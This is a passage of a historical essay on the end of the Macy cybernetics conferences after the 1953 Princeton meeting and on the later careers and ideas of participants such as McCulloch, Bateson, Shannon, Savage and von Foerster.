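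McCulloch held psychoanalysis to the same standard and thought it failed. In a 1953 speech to the Chicago Literary Club, "The Past of a Delusion", he attacked Freud's evidence, motives and sex life. Hayles recounts that he ended by advising his audience not to argue with psychoanalysts, who would only interpret any objection as unconscious hostility. When Kubie heard about the speech, he told a colleague that it came from McCulloch's personal frustrations. McCulloch had always exempted Kubie from his scorn for the profession, and both men came to Princeton. After seven years of meetings, McCulloch, the chairman, and Kubie, the group's most persistent psychoanalyst, still didn't agree on what would count as an answer to an objection.

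### The missing discussion

According to the foreword of the Princeton volume, the interrupted presentations would not have made an effective publication. This reason is slightly strange, since the foundation had published the members' arguments and interruptions in the four earlier volumes of Transactions.

Letters in McCulloch's papers give a better explanation. Hayles reports that Fremont-Smith and McCulloch wanted to publish the transcript as usual, but Teuber, the junior editor, thought it was too rambling and unfocused. On 8 November 1954 Teuber wrote to Fremont-Smith, asking that his name be removed from the list of editors if the others went ahead. McCulloch evidently replied sharply, since Teuber wrote to him defensively on 22 November. Teuber denied that he was protecting his reputation and said he couldn't get the transcript into any sort of shape. He granted it "a few sparks",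 but found "not enough of the old fire", and thought printing it would detract from the earlier volumes.

As a compromise, Mead proposed that the three speakers publish their talks as formal papers, with McCulloch's summary as an introduction. When the volume appeared in 1955, the summary was in an appendix.

The American Society for Cybernetics describes Teuber's letter as a threat to resign and takes the episode as a sign that the long-standing members were tired. The letters support a narrower conclusion, because Teuber was judging a transcript he had to edit, and a lively conversation can make a hopeless transcript. Fremont-Smith and McCulloch had both been at the meeting and still wanted to print the transcript. Teuber's remark about the old fire does suggest that he found the discussion itself weaker than before. That was one man's opinion, but he was well informed, having attended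 since 1947 and edited all the earlier volumes.

Teuber wrote his letters more than eighteen months after the last conference, so the dispute can't have influenced the decision to end the series.

### Why there was no eleventh meeting

The simplest explanation is that the group had used up its term. The foundation's format gave each conference group five annual meetings, and the cybernetics group held five annual meetings from 1949 to 1953.

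It is reasonable to count 1949 as the first year of a new term, although McCulloch didn't mention one. The group had already met five times by the spring of 1948, so on a strict count of meetings the series should have ended then. But the group changed its arrangements after the fifth meeting. McCulloch wrote that the members moved to annual meetings and decided to keep the group together as nearly as possible, replacing the few people they had lost. The Transactions also began with the sixth meeting.

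Bateson remembered McCulloch planning for a fixed period, which fits this explanation. In the 1976 interview with Mead, he said that McCulloch had "a design for how the shape of the conversation would run over five years". Asked what the design was, he replied, "Who knows?" Mead thought the design was more or less what had happened. Neither said which five years Bateson meant, and he was speaking more than two decades after the last conference.

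McCulloch knew before anyone had spoken at Princeton that it would be the final meeting. The best evidence is his summary, where he refers to "the theme of this, our last meeting, in which we expect to range" over the study of meaning. Elsewhere in the same text he uses "last" to mean "previous", but it can't mean that here because he is describing a meeting that hasn't happened yet. A disappointing discussion in April 1953 may have confirmed that it was time to stop, but it didn't cause the decision.

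Evidence is also lacking that the foundation wanted to give up such meetings. *The History of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation* (Tudico, 2012) presents the cybernetics conferences as the best expression of the foundation's belief in bringing disciplines together, but gives no reason for their end. Conferences "remained a staple" of the foundation's work in the later years of Willard Rappleye's presidency (1941–1965). The foundation did shift its main interest from medical research to medical education, but Tudico dates this to the middle and late 1950s, too late to explain a decision made by April 1953. The book is an official history and was unlikely to dwell on disappointments. Still, the foundation's other conference series went on, and former members of the cybernetics group attended some of them.

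Tudico, Hayles and the American Society for Cybernetics cite no document in which the foundation explains why it stopped, and no request from the members for more meetings, though either may exist. Heims, the Society's main source, warns in the preface to *The Cybernetics Group* that he has told only a portion of a complex story. Hayles, who used both McCulloch's and Fremont-Smith's papers, writes that nobody thought of suggesting further conferences, but she says this when discussing Mead's compromise, by which time the group had not met for a year and a half.

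The five-meeting term explains why the series stopped when it did, but the group had started afresh once before, in 1949. Fatigue, lost members and disappointment may explain why it didn't do so again, though the evidence for each is uneven.

Wiener and von Neumann had left, but the group had not collapsed. The American Society for Cybernetics lists no further departures in 1953, and Northrop and Savage returned that year. In his summary, McCulloch wished that Wiener were still with them but mentioned the other losses only in passing.

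The case for disappointment is stronger over a common language, which *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022) describes as an explicit aim of the conferences. The social scientist Lawrence Frank raised the need for one at the first meeting, and the American Society for Cybernetics reports that Fremont-Smith opened each conference with a reminder of it. By 1953 the members could often follow one another, which had not been true in 1946. McCulloch wrote that they had learned one another's languages, but that is different from creating a shared one. His request to avoid two of the group's favourite terms suggests that some of the words they did share were causing trouble. Temple Burling, an outsider who had been reading the published Transactions, also noticed a lack of progress. In March 1954 he wrote to McCulloch that he was surprised to find the group stuck "at this late date"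 on the unconscious.

The frankest complaints came in 1969, when Fremont-Smith, near the end of his career, asked people who had attended his various conferences what they had thought of them. Gerard replied that the endless tangents had frustrated him so much that he hadn't wished to attend later meetings. He had given a presentation in 1952, so if he meant the cybernetics series, Princeton was the only meeting his frustration could have kept him from. Savage recalled the excitement of mixing with brilliant people as a young man, but also a frequent suspicion that the emperor had no clothes. Although he had come to Princeton, he wrote, "Cybernetics itself seemed to me to be mostly baloney."

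## Where the participants and their ideas went after 1953

After Princeton, Savage went back to finishing *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and most of the other participants also returned to work they had begun before the last conference. Mead later complained that the group had hoped to use a common language for interdisciplinary research, but "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby (2008) quotes her in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* and suggests that perhaps it had never come together.

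The participants did not even move about very much.

| Participant | Workplace in April 1953 | Next permanent move |
|---|---|---|
| McCulloch | MIT, since 1952 | None |
| Pitts | MIT | None |
| Grey Walter | Burden Neurological Institute, Bristol | None |
| Mead | American Museum of Natural History, New York | None |
| G. Evelyn Hutchinson, ecologist | Yale | None |
| Von Foerster | University of Illinois | None |
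| Bateson | Veterans' hospital, Palo Alto, since 1949 | Virgin Islands, 1963 |
| Savage | University of Chicago | University of Michigan, 1960 |
| Teuber | New York University | MIT, about 1960 |
| Henry Quastler, radiologist | University of Illinois | Brookhaven National Laboratory, mid-1950s |
| Shannon | Bell Laboratories | MIT, 1956 |
| Bar-Hillel | MIT | Hebrew University, Jerusalem, 1953 |

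Half of these twelve people stayed where they were until they retired or died. According to MIT News' *An RLE timeline*, in 1950 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, a Macy guest, joined MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, where McCulloch and Pitts worked, and Shannon followed in 1956. The group did not re-form even with so many of them at MIT, and Wiener, who was also there, was not speaking to McCulloch or Pitts.

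### Brain science

McCulloch and Pitts's best-known result at MIT concerned frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts described recording signals from single fibres of the optic nerve while a frog looked at moving objects. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, which suited the assumption that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the scene. The MIT group used discs, rectangles and other shapes, which they moved with a magnet around the inside of an aluminium hemisphere.

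They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to small dark objects with a curved outline, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fibres for curved objects respond best when something small and dark enters their part of the scene, stops, and then moves about intermittently. They do not respond to changes in the lighting or to a moving background, even a picture of grass and flowers. The researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Much of the processing that picks out an insect therefore happens in the frog's eye, before any signal reaches the brain.

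Lettvin and colleagues described this work as an outgrowth of McCulloch and Pitts's 1947 paper, which proposed how a brain recognises shapes. McCulloch had said at Princeton that this theory was probably wrong. The 1947 paper started with circuits that could recognise shapes, while the 1959 work started with recordings. From these the group concluded that the frog's brain was unlikely to use processes like those in the earlier theory. They left the question open for animals that recognise forms in ways a frog does not.

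In Bristol, Grey Walter found better evidence for the kind of learning he had described at Princeton. In 1964 he and his colleagues played people a click, followed a second later by flashes of light that they could stop by pressing a button. After some repetitions, a slow negative voltage developed over the front of the head between the click and the flashes. It faded after the researchers stopped presenting the flashes. Unlike the fading responses he had reported in 1953, this voltage depended on a connection between two stimuli. It was a sign of expectation, though it did not show how a brain keeps track of coincidences.

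Teuber had been studying war veterans with brain injuries since the 1940s. In 1955 he gave the name "double dissociation" to a test of whether two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. If patients with damage in one area fail a memory test but pass a vision test, the memory test may just be harder. The case for separate abilities is much stronger if patients with damage elsewhere do the reverse. This argument does not depend on cybernetics, and neuropsychologists still use it.

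### Language and computing

Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation at MIT since 1951 and organised the first conference on it there in 1952. Back in Jerusalem, he became the field's most famous sceptic. In 1960 he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" must mean a playpen, because a toy box will not fit inside a writing pen. A program would need such knowledge about practically everything, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect anyone to supply it. He was right that the problem was difficult, but programs trained on enormous amounts of text have since overcome it and now translate the sentence correctly.

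Shannon had attended three Macy meetings with people who hoped that his information theory was relevant to the social sciences, but he had doubts about its spread. In 1955 the chairman of an engineers' group on information theory asked whether its members should extend their interests to subjects such as biology, psychology and management. Shannon replied in 1956 with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon". Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his judgement that information theory had been "sold, if not oversold" and his warning that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences.

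Shannon was still open to ambitious projects, however. He and three colleagues wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), in which they asked for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. One of their seven topics was networks of artificial neurons, and they listed Pitts and McCulloch among those who had already worked on such networks.

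The split between people interested in the brain and people interested in programs was probably gradual, though Umpleby dates it to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. McCulloch and the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a Macy guest in 1952, both came to the workshop. But John McCarthy, who organised it, did want some distance from cybernetics. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

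### The human sciences

In 1952 Bateson began a project in Palo Alto, California, on paradoxes in communication. It led to "Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia" (1956), which he wrote with Don Jackson, Jay Haley and John Weakland. They described a trap they called the double bind. Again and again, someone on whom a child depends makes a demand and contradicts it at another level, perhaps by tone or gesture, while the child can neither escape nor comment on the contradiction. In one case, a young man recovering in hospital puts his arm around his visiting mother, and she stiffens. When he takes his arm away, she asks whether he no longer loves her.

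The double-bind theory continued the interest in paradox that Bateson had brought to the Macy meetings, but it did badly as an explanation of schizophrenia. Bateson and his colleagues admitted they had not tested it statistically, and later researchers did not find good evidence that double binds in families cause the illness. The theory also encouraged doctors to blame mothers. It lasted longer as a way of observing how family members deal with one another, and it strongly influenced family therapy.

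Bateson, Mead and Fremont-Smith also continued to meet at the Macy Foundation's *Group Processes* conferences, which began in September 1954. At the second, in October 1955, Bateson discussed monkeys he had watched at a zoo in San Francisco. A playful nip looks like a bite, yet the other monkey does not treat it as an attack. Bateson concluded that the animals must exchange some signal meaning "this is play".

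### Statistics and biology

Savage's 1954 book set out rules for making consistent choices under uncertainty. In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais had shown that Savage's own choices broke them. Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

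In the book, Savage imagined each choice as a lottery with 100 tickets. For 89 of them, the prize is the same whichever option he takes, so they should not affect his decision. In both choices, the other 11 tickets offer either $500,000 each or $2.5 million on ten and nothing on one. Savage decided that he had made a mistake in the second choice and changed it. Because his theory was about how people should choose, his mistake did not refute it.

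Quastler, who had spoken to the Macy group in 1952, tried to apply Shannon's measure of information to biology. He and the physicist Sydney Dancoff estimated the number of bits needed to specify a human being, but their estimate depended heavily on whether they counted atoms or molecules. After a second symposium on the subject, in 1956, Quastler conceded that information theory was good for showing what could not be done but had not yet led biologists to new facts.

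Hutchinson had told the first Macy meeting about circular processes in lakes and animal populations. He had taught at Yale since 1928 and never needed a position in cybernetics. His most influential idea, from 1957, was a geometrical definition of a species' niche. If a species can live between 5 and 15 degrees and eat food between 1 and 4 millimetres long, those limits form a rectangle on a graph. A third condition turns the rectangle into a box, and *n* conditions define a region in *n* dimensions, which is the niche. Ecologists could then ask exactly where the niches of two competing species overlap.

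### Keeping the name

Some people tried to set up organisations devoted to cybernetics, and Europeans were the first to form one that lasted. Grey Walter helped to organise an international congress at Namur, Belgium, in June 1956, which led to the founding of the International Association for Cybernetics the following January. One speaker, Albert Uttley, proposed that the nervous system learns by computing conditional probabilities. Grey Walter had discussed a similar problem at Princeton.

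In the United States, von Foerster spent a sabbatical year with Rosenblueth and McCulloch and then founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958. He wanted to know how a system could become more orderly without anyone arranging its parts. He used Shannon's measure of redundancy,

R = 1 − H/H_max

where H is the average information in the system's states and H_max is the highest value it could have. If a system is equally likely to be in any of eight states, H and H_max are both 3 bits and R is zero. If it settles into two of the eight, with equal probability, H falls to 1 bit and R rises to 2/3. Von Foerster called a system self-organising if R increases.

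He illustrated this with a box of small magnetised cubes. When the box is shaken at random, the cubes come together and those whose faces attract each other stick, so disorderly shaking from outside can produce an orderly structure. He called this "order from noise". But the structure's shape depends on how the cubes are magnetised, so not all of the order comes from the noise.

The laboratory held a symposium on self-organisation at Allerton Park, Illinois, on 8–9 June 1960, funded by the United States Navy. Only two of the 38 participants, von Foerster and McCulloch, had been regular members of the Macy group, although people have described the symposium as a continuation of the Macy conferences. Most of the others were engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians. Ashby also attended, and an invitation he received there led to his move from England to Illinois.

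The American Society for Cybernetics, founded in 1964, at first had even less to do with the Macy group. Umpleby traces it to fears that the Soviet Union was ahead in cybernetics, which some Soviet officials hoped would help them run a planned economy. The founders he names came from a Washington luncheon club and included people from the CIA, IBM and the Atomic Energy Commission, but no one from the Macy meetings. Macy participants became involved later, with McCulloch as the first elected president and Mead, Gerard and Bar-Hillel as speakers at the Society's first symposium in October 1967.

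### Including the observer

Mead had spent seven years watching the members of the Macy group try to talk to each other. In her talk "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", she made the practical suggestion that people who studied communication and control should apply what they knew to their own society and the way its members communicated.

Von Foerster turned it into a broader programme, which he named "second-order cybernetics" at a meeting of the Society in 1974. This programme includes the observer in the system being described. For example, an engineer can describe how a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. A second-order account also covers who chose 20 degrees and why the engineer counts the thermostat, but not the person who sets it, as part of the system.

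The frog experiments provided one route to this position. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist who co-wrote "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), later often visited von Foerster's laboratory. A frog will snap at any small object that moves like an insect, so what it sees depends on how its nervous system works. Maturana applied similar reasoning to scientists, and wrote in 1970 that "anything said is said by an observer". The 1959 paper limits its interpretation to frogs. Even a frog will go hungry if it keeps snapping at things it cannot eat, so an observer's descriptions may depend on the observer without all being equally good.

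Umpleby gives practical reasons why the movement stayed small. In the early 1970s Congress cut off military funding for research without a military purpose, which hurt the Illinois laboratory, and von Foerster retired in 1976. In 1987 the American Society for Cybernetics decided to focus almost entirely on second-order cybernetics. Its membership, which had usually been below 400, fell to about 100. Interest was stronger in Europe, and the ideas also reached family therapists in Palo Alto.

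The Society's #NewMacy meetings began in September 2020 with the question "Why can't cybernetics tame pandemics?" Pangaro and Temizel count five meetings by July 2022, three of them on the harmful effects of artificial intelligence. The meetings were open to people of different generations and countries, unlike the invitation-only original Macy conferences, and were more tightly organised. At the third, participants wrote for three minutes, had less than a minute each to present their notes, and then talked in small groups.

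Salvaggio's *New Macy Session 3* gives an edited transcript of that meeting. One participant, Michael Hohl, asked what would make an approach to education "distinctly cybernetic". He suggested feedback, curiosity, humility and room for error, though a good teacher might value all of these without having heard of cybernetics. Another participant, Eve Pinsker, objected to asking what "cybernetics" could contribute, and wanted people to say which ideas or members of the community they meant.

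### Whether there was a field to break up

Historians have disagreed about the outcome partly because they followed different people. In *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims recalls that he first read the members' publications as contributions to their separate disciplines, but his study "simply would not cohere". He then turned to conversations and to the elite groups that decide what researchers fund, publish and take seriously. This let him present the Macy meetings as an influence on social science in postwar America even though the members agreed on little. His interviews and letters are good evidence of such connections, but the meetings themselves are weaker evidence for his emphasis on social science because, by Dupuy's count, most of the discussion was about other subjects.

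Dupuy's book *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000) treats the group as the starting point of cognitive science, the study of the mind as a system that processes information. His main evidence is the work of McCulloch and Pitts, who treated thinking as something a logical machine could do. Lettvin, in *Warren and Walter*, considers their 1943 paper a foundation of computing and says it most influenced later researchers in artificial intelligence. Lettvin was a close friend of both men, but the Dartmouth proposal's reference to their work supports his account. McCarthy's wish to avoid Wiener may help explain why later researchers so seldom acknowledged the connection to the group.

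Dupuy traces the beginnings of a second line of descent, second-order cybernetics, to the reception of Ashby's "homeostat" at the 1952 meeting. When a disturbance pushed one of the machine's four connected units beyond its limits, that unit switched at random to new settings until the whole machine was stable again. The result looked purposeful, but nothing inside the machine worked out what to do. Several members found it hard to accept such blind trial and error as a model of the mind. Umpleby instead traces second-order cybernetics to McCulloch. The two histories therefore place McCulloch at the origin of rival movements, which is a good reason to doubt any simple account of descent.

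The historian Ronald Kline doubts that there was ever a single cybernetics. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of his book *The Cybernetics Moment*, quotes his contrast between the field's two most famous theorists. Shannon encoded signals to send them efficiently despite noise, while Wiener separated signals from noise to predict what the signals would do next. *The Disunity of Cybernetics and the Digital* (Kline, 2017) extended the argument to the human sciences, and in 2020 Kline compared Bateson's use of cybernetics with that of Herbert Simon, George Miller, Karl Deutsch and Talcott Parsons. None of those four had belonged to the Macy group, so the ideas had also spread beyond its members.

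Psychologists kept the parts of information theory that worked for their own problems and did not need a unified science to do so. In 1956, for example, the psychologist Miller reported that people could reliably tell apart only about six musical pitches, or roughly 2.5 bits. Shannon's measure was useful for describing this limit. But people could remember about seven items whether each was a binary digit, worth 1 bit, or a decimal digit, worth 3.3 bits, so the number of bits was the wrong measure for memory.

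In a 2003 essay for the American Society for Cybernetics, Whitaker argues that the Macy group never "gelled" as a coherent body. Its members arrived and left as mathematicians and psychologists, and none of them claimed to have become a "cybernetician". Most of their careers after 1953 fit this account. Von Foerster is the clearest exception, since he joined in 1949 as a physicist working on electron tubes and spent much of the rest of his life building institutions for cybernetics. The others had never left their own fields. The end of the series ended their regular conversation, along with Mead's hope that it would lead to joint research.

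In the History of Anthropology Review, the anthropologist Samuel Gerald Collins questions whether agreement was the right goal. He acknowledges that cybernetics had "fizzled out" in anthropology by the 1970s, but values how Mead and Bateson kept interrupting general claims with examples from other cultures that didn't fit them. In 1950, when Licklider presented measurements of how much speech can be distorted and still be understood, Mead turned the discussion to what counts as translation between languages. Collins admits that this did little for Licklider's work, but thinks it opened a different and interesting question. This is a fair defence of the discussion, though it doesn't show that such discussions amounted to a field.
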